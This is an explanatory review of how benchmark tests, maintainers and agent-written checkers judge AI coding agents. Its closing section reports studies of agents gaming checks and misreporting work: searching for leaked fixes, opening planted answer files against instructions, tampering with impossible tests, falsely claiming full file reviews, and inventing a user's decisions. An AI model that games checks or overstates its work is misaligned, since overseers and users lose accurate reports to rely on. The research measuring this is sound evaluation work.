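In a study from March 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, compared test results with the decisions of maintainers, the people who look after a project's code. It recruited four maintainers of three projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. All three appear in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 SWE-bench tasks that experts had screened for fairness. The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests by five models without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed.

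Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with their own past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They approved only 68%. METR divided each model's approval rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into a score of 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated grader, compared with 35 points before it. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after allowing for their inconsistency.

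The maintainers rejected passing patches for three main reasons: the patch didn't properly fix the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because it was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Only the first two mean that the program does the wrong thing. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to fix the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Claude models.

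METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents. But the agents were at a disadvantage because they had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after a reviewer comments on it. METR stresses that the result doesn't show a limit on what the agents can do. Many complaints about style would probably disappear after one round of feedback or with better instructions.

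The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the 24-point gap may not hold for current agents. METR found some sign that the gap was widening, but the trend mostly disappeared among models that were the best available when released. Newer figures on test errors come from a different kind of study, in which auditors examine the tests or run extra checks on patches that passed.

### Tests that reject correct code

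To select the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and make sure their tests were fair, three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidates. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 selected problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious flaws in 59.4%. The audit covered only these harder problems, but even if all the others were sound, 16% of the benchmark would be flawed. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide to how that research group runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

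In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a detail that the issue didn't mention. One issue was a request for pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so they crashed on a correct solution that used any other name before they could check what it did. In another 18.8%, the tests covered more than the issue did. An issue for the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but the human-written fix resolved three bugs, and the tests checked all of them.

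Passing tests like these can be a sign that a model has seen the code before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which wasn't specified in the issue. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of Django, a web framework. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks.

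Less than five months later it withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Of the 731 public tasks, AI investigators supervised by a researcher found 200 broken ones (27%), and a team of software engineers found 249 (34%). By then the best models were passing 80.3% of the tasks. Sound tasks could account for at most 66–73 points of that score, so at least 8 to 14 points came from broken ones. Some of the broken tasks that the models passed probably had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

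### Wrong rewards in training

Training sets usually get less scrutiny than benchmarks. According to Zhang and colleagues, a task enters the collections they discuss once the old code fails its tests and the human fix passes them. They audited one such collection, SWE-Gym, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which compared every fail-to-pass test with the issue. When a test looked too strict, an agent wrote an alternative fix that followed the issue and ran the tests on it. They counted a task as flawed only if the tests rejected such a fix and the model that wrote the fix considered it reasonable.

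Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% were flawed in this way. One task was to make the data library pandas warn users that it would stop accepting a certain kind of input, but the tests required the exact wording of the human-written warning, which the model had to guess. All eight attempts in one training group added a warning. Two reproduced the original sentence and were rewarded for passing, while four others failed only because they worded it differently.

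Zhang and colleagues also looked for false acceptances, on tasks that had survived the audit. A model with 9 billion parameters had written 1,854 different patches that passed the tests. The researchers counted a patch as wrong only if both auditing models classified it as wrong and a script showed that it changed something the human fix had left alone. By this rule, 26.1% of the patches were wrong and another 37.3% were unclear. Two of the researchers checked 15 of the patches counted as wrong, without seeing the verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong and the other that 12 were, so some of the 26.1% may be fine. But the rule also misses incomplete fixes, such as the faulty `split_bill`, because the old function got 1,100 cents wrong too. A stronger model might write fewer wrong patches, so the figure may not apply to today's best agents.

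Dropping the tasks a model never solves would remove mostly flawed tasks, but it would change little, because a task has almost no effect on GRPO training when every attempt at it fails. In a training set of 512 tasks that Zhang and colleagues drew from the collection, 74% of the never-solved tasks were flawed, compared with 20% of those the model sometimes solved. The flawed tasks that the model sometimes solved would remain, and they supplied about a fifth of the groups that did affect training.

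The researchers tested how much this mattered by training the same small model on different sets of 512 tasks, three times per set. The table shows the average share of tasks the model then solved on two benchmarks.

| Training tasks | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original tasks, never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
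| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests for wrong patches | 62.6% | 57.3% |

The gains from auditing are modest, and results within a row typically varied by one to four points between runs. But averaged over the two benchmarks, every run on audited tasks improved more than any run on the original ones. Most of that difference comes from removing and replacing bad tasks, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a repaired issue. Repair can still make a large difference to a single task. In one case, adding a sentence that stated a missing requirement raised the model's successes from zero to seven out of eight attempts.

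The extra tests caught about a quarter of the false acceptances in a sample of training patches, but they made no detectable difference to the final scores. False acceptances may still do harm in training. The extra tests covered only 143 tasks, and the benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer such patches might not score higher.

### Stronger oracles

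More tests of the same kind help only if someone thinks of the right inputs. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of test that rely less on guessing what might go wrong. Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the code on that team, which builds Anthropic's coding agent. Osmani reports no error rates for the tests, so the recommendation is based on practice rather than measurement.

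An *end-to-end test* follows a whole task as a user would, such as adding an item to a cart, paying and reaching the confirmation page. Every part of an online shop can pass its own tests while the checkout fails because the payment form never loads. An end-to-end test catches that failure, and it can give the agent a screenshot of a disabled button instead of just a timeout message.

End-to-end tests are slower than tests of single functions and more likely to be *flaky* (to sometimes fail when the code is correct). Osmani warns that an agent learns from flaky tests to run them again instead of fixing the code. Slow tests lead it to test many changes together, which makes the faulty change harder to find. Osmani's view that end-to-end tests are difficult to fool holds only for the path each test follows. For example, a test that pays a bill of 1,000 cents would not show what happens at 1,100.

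A *property test* starts from a rule that should hold for every input. A software library then generates thousands of inputs to look for one that breaks the rule. Osmani's examples include the rules that decoding an encoded message returns the original, an account balance never goes below zero, and running a data migration twice has the same effect as running it once. For `split_bill`, the obvious rule is that the shares add up to the bill. About a third of bills split three ways leave two cents over, so a test with 20 random bills would miss the bug only about three times in 10,000.

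The rule also accepts a correct function whichever person pays the extra cent, so it avoids the false rejection in the original test. But it would also accept a function that charges the whole bill to one person. A second rule, that no two shares differ by more than a cent, would reject that function. Somebody still has to think of the rules, and many requirements, such as a clear error message, are hard to express as rules.

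A *differential test* runs an old program and a new one on the same inputs and compares the results. The old program's results serve as the expected answers, so nobody has to write them. Osmani suggests using random inputs or a sample of real traffic, ignoring irrelevant differences such as spacing, and keeping a list of changes that people have approved.

This works best when the new program should behave exactly like the old one. It is much less useful for a bug fix. Comparing the old `split_bill` with a correct version would flag every bill that doesn't divide evenly, since the old answers were wrong. Comparing a patch with a human fix avoids that problem, but Wu and colleagues point out that two correct programs may give different acceptable outputs or handle unspecified inputs differently. Someone therefore has to check any mismatch against the requirement before calling the patch wrong.

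### The old program as an answer key

Rebuilding the source code of old video games allows an unusually strict comparison. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids*, from October 2026, describes *matching decompilation*, which aims to produce source code that compiles to exactly the same bytes as the original game. An agent can compare and retry for hours without a person judging the result. Volunteers had already spent five or six years on many of these projects, and AI is largely finishing the remaining work. Koebler (2026) reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* that by mid-October AI had made the work so easy that one community of enthusiasts was closing.

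If the rebuilt game's bytes match the original's, it has to behave the same way on the same machine, which no set of tests can guarantee. But a match doesn't show that anyone can understand the new source code, since names and comments usually aren't kept in the finished program. Matching also requires the new version to keep every bug in the old one.

Companies that rewrite a program in another language can't expect the two versions to match byte for byte, so they compare behaviour. *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (Toub, 2026) describes a rewrite of the software that runs GitHub's coding agent, which came to 800,000 lines of Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the work took about 14.5 weeks and 128 pull requests, with automated tests and human review. The Rust code could run alongside the remaining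 TypeScript, and GitHub kept releasing versions throughout. Moving one piece at a time makes it easier to trace a fault to the change that caused it. But the pull requests averaged more than 6,000 lines each, so the reviewers presumably relied heavily on the tests.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The move covered 535,496 lines and took 11 days, with up to about 64 copies of Claude working at once. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system they made almost 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the rewrite after the whole suite had passed on every platform, with no tests deleted or skipped, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running.

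The rewrite still introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also added a file to the list that Bun watches for changes. Zig runs such a line in every version of the program, but Rust leaves its equivalent out of the version that users receive. As a result, automatic page updates stopped working for some projects, though they still worked in the developers' debugging version.

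One test also failed because of an improvement. It gave Bun a configuration file nested 25,000 levels deep and passed only if Bun reported an error, because the old version couldn't read a file that deep. The Rust version used less memory per level and read the file, so the test failed.

Faithful copying also carried over old mistakes. A temporary value left in the Rust code cut the number of long filenames that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit and crashed Bun through an indexing error that Claude had copied from the Zig code, where the higher limit had kept it from being triggered. The team later went beyond the original test suite and ran Bun's parsers on 100 billion generated inputs, which led to about 15 proposed fixes.

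The first Rust release of Bun fixes 128 bugs that the team can reproduce in the last Zig version. One leaked about 3 MB of memory every time a program used Bun to bundle its files. The Zig version had these bugs despite its large test suite, so an exact copy in Rust could have passed the same tests with all 128 bugs.

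## Can a coding agent write the tests that judge it?

Most of the tests in the last section came from people or from an older version of the program. New work often has no tests yet, so the agent writes its own and runs them. If the agent misunderstands the task, it can put the same misunderstanding into both the code and the test, and the test will pass. If somebody else writes the test and misreads the task, the code will probably fail it, which gives someone a reason to look.

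Suppose a shop that charges for shipping on every order asks for free shipping on orders of at least $50. It means $50 after discounts, but the agent takes it to mean the full price. It writes this function and test:

```python
def ships_free(price, discount):
    return price >= 50

def test_ships_free():
    assert ships_free(60, 15)
    assert not ships_free(40, 0)
```

The test passes, but its first line describes a customer who pays $45 for a $60 order, so the shop wants to charge that customer for shipping. Running the code doesn't reveal the agent's mistake, because it shows only that the function does what the agent expected. More tests from the same agent would probably repeat the mistake.

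### When agents write tests, and what they run

Agents often write their tests last. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) examined 6,728 SWE-bench Verified patches that GitHub's Copilot agent had written with 18 models. All of them passed the benchmark's tests, and 81.5% added or changed tests. In 52% of the test-editing patches with a traceable history, the agent wrote all of its surviving tests after the last code change that the fix needed. It wrote at least one of them before that change in only 17%.

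Only 8.7% of these patches came with a record of a test failing before the fix and passing after it. The rate ranged from 38% for GPT-6 Astra to 0% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which seldom edited tests. A missing record doesn't prove that the agent never reproduced the bug, since it may have used a temporary script and deleted it. But a test that has only run on the finished code might also pass on the broken code. An agent that writes its test last can also take the expected answer from what the code already does.

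These patches were all successes, so they don't show how often an agent's own tests pass on wrong code. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Done, But Still Working*, looked at 893 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, passed the tests it had chosen. They ran the benchmark's hidden tests on each patch as it stood when the chosen tests first passed.

| What the agent had run | Share of runs | Patches that were wrong |
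|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 28% |
| Other tests from the project | 21% | 40% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 40% |
| Unclear | 22% | 30% |

In the first row, the agent ran the right test file, but without the hidden tests, which the benchmark adds only for grading. More than a quarter of these patches were still wrong. The third row covers only about 45 runs, so its error rate is imprecise.

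The model usually kept working after this first pass, mostly by running more tests and cleaning up. With mini-SWE-agent, a simple agent program, the patch was still wrong at that point in 25–34% of runs, and the model later fixed it in only 2–6% of runs. The extra work helped more in SWE-agent, a more elaborate program in which the same model changed its patch more often. In 386 runs with SWE-agent, the model fixed 24 wrong patches after the first pass and broke three right ones.

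### What a strict test costs

A test can also fail correct code, and checking it against a single known fix won't reveal that. In *SWEPATCHTEST*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore had coding agents write tests for 619 issues and ran the tests on 82,579 patches from earlier agent runs. About a third of the patches passed the official tests. The researchers left out issues whose official tests looked weak or too closely tied to one solution, and issues that every agent could easily reproduce, so the remaining issues are harder than average.

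The table shows five of the agents, named by their models. The last column gives the share of issues for which the agent's tests reproduced the problem, accepted every correct patch and rejected every incorrect one.

| Model | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Issues with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2% | 83.7% | 7.9% |
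| Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.6% | 80.2% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 74.1% | 5.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most wrong patches but accepted only half of the correct ones. Each line added to a test can help catch a wrong patch, but unless it checks a real requirement, it can also reject a correct patch that differs in a detail the issue leaves open.

Strict tests can be worth using, even if they reject some correct patches, when a pass is better evidence that a patch is correct. Passing Claude Opus 4.8's tests multiplies the odds that a patch is correct by about 3, compared with 4.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol's tests and about 4.7 for Claude Opus 5's. But Claude Opus 5's tests also accept a third more of the correct patches than GPT-5.6 Sol's do. These ratios are rough because the rates are averages over issues, but GPT-5.6 Sol's tests seem to reject many correct patches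 without making a pass more trustworthy than one from Claude Opus 5's tests.

Those rejections matter little if the agent has many other patches to choose from. But if its only patch is correct, a bad test can lead it to change code that already works.

One of GPT-5.6 Sol's tests made both errors. The issue was that Caddy, a web server, failed to start when a setting called `default_bind` listed more than one address. The test failed on the old code and passed on the human fix. But it also required an error message when the setting was empty, which the issue never mentioned, so it rejected a correct patch. It didn't check the order of the addresses, so it accepted a patch that the official tests reject for getting the order wrong. The issue doesn't mention the order either, so the official tests may be wrong to reject that patch.

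The last column of the table makes the agents look worse than they are. Each issue has about 133 patches on average, and one wrong verdict fails the whole issue. GPT-5.6 Sol's lead in that column could be due to chance.

### Writing a checker for any task

Agents can also write checks for work that has no test suite, such as changing a customer's booking. *VerifierBench* gives an agent the same instructions and environment it would get to do the task, but asks it to write a program that passes or fails any attempt. It then runs this checker on attempts the agent hasn't seen. The collection has 222 tasks and 4,993 attempts. Some correct attempts reach the goal in an unusual but permitted way, and some wrong ones are meant to fool the checker.

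All 19 models' checkers were better at rejecting wrong attempts (79.2–96.3% rejected) than at accepting right ones (21.1–70.2% accepted). GPT-6 Astra did best overall, rejecting 94.6% of wrong attempts and accepting 67.4% of right ones. On average, checkers accepted 79% of right attempts when they only had to inspect which tools an agent had called, 40% for code changes, and 28% for tasks such as bookings, where they had to examine the agent's actions or their effects.

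In records for nine of the models, 88–96% of these false rejections came from checkers that rejected every attempt at their task. Such a checker would seem perfect if it were tested only on bad work, because every rejection would be correct.

In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker that accepted only a list of permitted operations. The list left out a harmless lookup of the customer's past disputes, which the task allowed. All nine correct attempts included the lookup, so the checker rejected them. The agent had tried the checker on its own solution, but that solution didn't use the lookup, and the trial never produced a pass because the agent had used up its allotted test runs.

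In other cases the agent finished its trials and still missed the problem. For a bug in Django, it wrote a checker that rejected any fix that changed `__init__.py`, although some correct fixes change that file. All of its trial fixes changed other files, so they passed. *VerifierBench* calls this *confirmatory self-testing*. It is the same mistake as in the shipping example, but made while testing a checker, because the trial solution and the checker share the same assumption.

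Raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort didn't solve the problem. It changed the agent's overall score by 1.3 points or less on a 100-point scale and made the agent far more likely to run out of test runs.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tried to get better checkers from the same models by giving them better instructions and materials. Their system, Veritas, adds three things to an ordinary coding agent:

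- A list of the evidence the checker will have when it runs. An agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so, so the checker has to trust the database over the conversation.
- A searchable library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance, law and airline service, because tasks often leave such rules unstated.
- Nine principles for writing checkers, such as judging outcomes instead of methods and making each comparison as loose as it can be while still telling right from wrong.

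All the systems in the comparison, including the plain coding agents, also tried each finished checker on a known failure, such as the environment before anyone has done any work. If the checker passed the failure, the agent had one chance to write a new checker.

The table shows how well the checkers agreed with official verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa. A missing verdict counted as an error. All the checkers used GLM-5.2 as the underlying model. Veritas is built on OpenCode, one of the seven plain agents in the comparison.

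| Benchmark | Plain OpenCode | Best plain agent | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.563 | 0.726 | 0.787 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.678 | 0.693 | 0.720 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 0.336 | 0.387 | 0.465 |
| TB-Science (scientific computing) | 0.474 | 0.474 | 0.548 |

The additions clearly helped OpenCode, but Veritas's lead over the best plain agent is small. The researchers ran each setup once, on 33 to 138 tasks, and designed the additions using tasks from the first two benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's coding agent outperformed Veritas on the three benchmarks where the researchers could compare the two.

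The writing principles mattered most on the customer-service tasks. Without them, agreement fell from 0.787 to 0.250, far below plain OpenCode. The agent still had the evidence list and the rule library, and it used them to write more checks, which rejected more correct work.

On Terminal-Bench, even Veritas's checkers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that agent-written checkers there err mostly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official ones more often accept wrong ones. The audit behind *VerifierBench* found that some official checkers made this error because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes, and it dropped 35 Terminal-Bench tasks for this reason.

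A likely reason for the contrast is that benchmark authors usually have a reference solution and can make sure their checker accepts it, while an agent that writes a checker from the task alone has no solution it knows to be correct. The pattern doesn't hold for every official check, though, since many of SWE-bench's human-written tests reject correct code.

### Training a model to write tests

Training on examples of test writing helps a model write tests. Lu and colleagues took a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that they had trained to repair code and added recordings of another model writing tests to its training. They compared two ways of choosing the recordings. The first kept recordings whose tests failed on the broken code and passed on the human fix. The second scored the tests on many right and wrong patches and kept the recordings with the best scores. The table shows the results,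 along with the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the model could then solve.

| Training data | Right patches accepted | Wrong patches rejected | Issues with no mistakes | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only | 25.3% | 20.8% | 1.3% | 67.5% |
| Plus tests chosen with one human fix | 44.0% | 59.0% | 2.3% | 69.5% |
| Plus tests chosen with many patches | 50.3% | 64.4% | 3.2% | 70.2% |
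| Twice as many of the latter | 51.6% | 72.1% | 3.9% | 71.8% |

Most of the improvement came from adding recordings of test writing, and selecting them better added a little more. The model also became better at repairing code and took about a quarter fewer steps on SWE-bench Verified. But it still made at least one mistake on more than 96% of the issues. The selection also depended on patches already checked with official tests, so the model didn't learn what a good test is from its own judgments.

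ReVeal, a method presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, uses reinforcement learning instead of recorded examples. The model writes a program, writes tests for it, runs them and uses the results to revise the program in the next turn. Training gives credit turn by turn, so the model learns to write tests as well as code. The model trained with three turns per problem but could keep improving its programs for more than 20 turns on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems. Those problems specify their inputs and outputs precisely, which leaves less room for misunderstandings like the one in the shipping example.

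### Checking the tests

The easiest check on a new test is to run it on the old code, where it should fail. This catches tests that would pass whatever the code did. It doesn't catch the shipping mistake. The old program never gave free shipping, so the agent's test fails before the change and passes after it. Among the agents Lu and colleagues tabulated, Claude Opus 5 most often wrote tests that failed on the broken code and passed on the human fix. It did this on 68% of issues, but judged every patch correctly on only 7%.

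Developers can enforce this habit. *VESTRUM* (Parashar, Douglass and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for repair tasks that stops Claude Code from changing a program until the agent has stated what must stay true and written a script to test it. Together with three other changes, the rule raised the share of hidden checks passed from 63.7% to 70.3% on eight difficult command-line tasks. The experiment doesn't show how much of that gain came from the rule.

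A second check is to confirm that a solution known to be right passes. This would catch the checkers that reject everything, and a correct `ships_free` function would expose the agent's bad test. But an agent that already had a correct function wouldn't need to write one, and its own attempt contains the same misreading as its test. A known solution is more often available when the program's behaviour shouldn't change, because the old version can serve as one.

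Even then, the check shows only that one right solution passes. *VerifierBench* recommends changing something the task leaves open, such as which file a fix edits, and confirming that the new version also passes. A separate trial should break one requirement and confirm that the checker rejects the result. The benchmark didn't measure how much either step would help.

The third check, *mutation testing*, plants faults by making small changes to finished code, then counts how many cause a test to fail. In `ships_free`, for example, a tool might replace `>=` with `>`. The agent's test would still pass because neither of its orders costs exactly $50, so the agent would know to add one that does.

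Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 faults in agents' patches for 271 tasks. The tests the agents had added caught 68.1% of the faults, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught more than a fifth of the faults that the benchmark's tests missed. Agents' tests are therefore worth keeping to protect against later changes that break the code.

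The agent's tests still leave gaps. In another experiment, the researchers deleted every block of a patch that could be removed without making the agent's tests or the project's existing tests fail. About 11% of the patches then stopped passing the benchmark's tests, usually because they had lost behaviour that only the benchmark's tests covered.

Mutation testing also takes the finished code as its standard. If a tool changed `price` to `price - discount` in the shipping function, the agent's test would fail and the tool would record a caught fault, even though the change made the function correct. The patches in the fault-planting experiment had all passed the benchmark's tests, so the 68.1% doesn't show how often an agent's tests catch its own misunderstandings. Only the shop can say what it meant by $50, but the test makes the agent's assumption easy to find. Somebody at the shop could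 object to free shipping for a $60 order with $15 off without reading the function.

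## Do agents cheat their checks or misreport the results?

The agent that wrote the free-shipping test made an honest mistake that its own test couldn't catch. An agent can also try to pass the check instead of doing the task, which researchers call *reward hacking*, or it can misreport what it did.

An agent writing the `split_bill` function makes a mistake if it overlooks the second leftover cent. It hacks the check if it reads the test and writes code that gives the right shares only for the bill in that test. If it tests one bill but reports testing hundreds, it misreports its work, even if the function is correct. The made-up test log in the Darwin Gödel Machine was a false report of this kind.

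Better tests catch more mistakes, but catching a false report requires comparing it with a record of what the agent did. Researchers can't observe an agent's intentions directly, so most of the studies below count actions, such as opening a file that held the answer or claiming to have read a file that the agent never opened.

### Searching for an answer that isn't there

When a coding task is taken from a project's history, a human fix already exists. If the agent's copy of the project includes later versions, the agent can find the fix and copy it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) cites an analysis by Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, in which most of one frontier model's successful solutions came from recovering the fix. Blocking access to the project's later history and the web lowered the model's score substantially.

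Gui tested whether models would look for the answer when there was none to find, using 20 hard tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui removed the later versions and blocked internet access. The agents could read the code but not change it. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a separate baseline.

An attempt counted as cheating if the agent searched for later versions of the project, for discarded data that might contain the fix, or for copies of the answer elsewhere on the machine or online. Ordinary browsing of the project's history didn't count, nor did writing out a fix the model remembered from training.

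Nearly every model searched on some tasks. Ten of the tasks came from FFmpeg and LLVM, and one of these was a build failure, where looking through the installed software is normal work. Of the other nine, two MiniMax models searched on eight each, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash on five each, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and MiMo V2.6 Flash on three each, and Kimi K2.7 Code on none. Claude Opus 4.8 didn't search on any of the 20 tasks, apart from checking installed packages for the build failure. Gui doesn't present these results as a ranking, and three runs per task are too few for a good one. The GPT models are missing because they didn't work with Gui's software.

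More models searched for an existing fix when the task was harder. The only two tasks where no model searched were correcting an email address in a file header and adding a missing label for an image format. In one run on a harder task, DeepSeek wrote in its reasoning that benchmarks often copy a whole project and that the fix might still be somewhere in the copy. It looked in several places, found nothing and went back to working on the bug.

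Gui thinks models learned to search for answers in training environments that leaked them. That would explain why they search even where it brings no reward, but Gui didn't examine how any of the models were trained. Some of the counted actions could be innocent, since an agent might list the source code on a machine to see how a library works. An agent that can't change the code also has fewer options when it gets stuck than one that can try out a fix.

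### Shortcuts planted on purpose

Deciding afterwards whether an action was a cheat takes judgement. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, avoided this by planting a shortcut themselves. To each of Terminal-Bench's 89 command-line tasks, they added a folder containing the reference solution and the tests. Software on the machine recorded every time the agent opened one of those files, so counting the cheats didn't require a model judge.

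Five agents each attempted every task under five sets of instructions. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No added instruction | Avoid unintended solutions | Avoid using leaked information | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
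| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The second column of figures is the most relevant to developers, because they would remove any shortcut they knew about. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models. More specific instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour in those four, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still opened the files in about one run in six when the instruction named the folder. In one run with the same instruction, GLM-5.2 reasoned that it had been forbidden to read the files but not to run them.

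The first column probably overstates cheating. Roth and colleagues say a notice in the folder told agents not to explore it, but the text they reproduce only explains what the files are for. In one run without added instructions, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. A recorded access also doesn't prove that the agent used what it saw. But the method detects only shortcuts that the researchers planted, so total cheating could be higher than the table suggests.

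Agents opened the files more often on harder tasks, as in Gui's study, but they didn't always wait until they were stuck. In half of the runs where an agent was given the general warning and opened the files, it first opened them in the first quarter of the run.

These rates don't carry over to other kinds of cheating. Roth and colleagues ran four of the models, all except Gemini, on two other tests. On ImpossibleBench, where a program can pass only by contradicting its specification, the models cheated on 78–100% of the tasks. On EvilGenie, they cheated on at most 2%. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. How often an agent tampers with impossible tests is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will copy leaked answers.

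### Claiming to have read the files

A false report can do harm even when the agent hasn't tried to cheat, because it can lead the reader to think no further checking is needed. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduced OverclaimBench to measure such false reports. Twelve models were each given five jobs reviewing a collection of files, such as auditing a billing service for security problems or vetting a set of mathematical proofs. Each collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. Nothing was broken or missing, and the prompt asked the agent to explain what its review had covered.

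The researchers then compared the final report with the record of the agent's actions. They counted a file as opened if the agent, or a helper agent it had started, saw even one line that appeared in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files in its report.

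The table shows the eight proprietary models. The last three columns break down the incomplete runs. Each model did 100 runs, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused three of the jobs and did 40.

| Model | Left a file unopened | Disclosed the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
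| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

The models differ in how they mislead. Grok 4.6 seldom claimed to have read everything, but it usually didn't mention the files it had skipped. Claude Opus 5 disclosed skipped files most often, but when it didn't, it always claimed to have read everything. The four open models fell within the same range. A model judge sorted the reports into these categories. It received the list of unopened files, so it only had to interpret what each report claimed.

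The researchers had also planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that opened every file. The unread files are enough to explain the difference. An agent that admits to skipping files could miss just as many defects, but its user would know where to look for them. Requiring agents to hand parts of the job to helper agents increased the number of files they opened, though most of the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

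### Test rates and real rates

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, published in August 2026 by the research organisation Transluce, looks for the same problem in ordinary work. It covers 8,600 coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. Claude Opus 5 judged whether the agent had made its work sound more complete or better tested than the record supported, which Transluce calls *overselling*. GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against every verdict of severe overselling, and people reviewed the disagreements while refining the judge's instructions.

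Severe overselling appeared in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions. A case was severe if the agent's conduct was flagrant or if the consequences were serious, such as an untested change going live. In one session, an agent was supposed to ask a user 16 questions about a project, but the tool for asking them was broken and returned empty answers. The agent invented the user's decisions, saved them in a file that other agents would rely on and presented them to the user, who had never seen the questions.

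The 2% figure for real sessions covers only severe cases, so it isn't comparable with the figure of more than half for test runs. Transluce found some overselling in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions, and the comparable OverclaimBench figure, which also counts complete reviews, is 55% of runs. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar result using human annotators, who found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 reports sampled from SWE-chat. Its definition differs somewhat from Transluce's, but the agreement makes it less likely that Transluce's figure of about a third is merely an artefact of the model judge.

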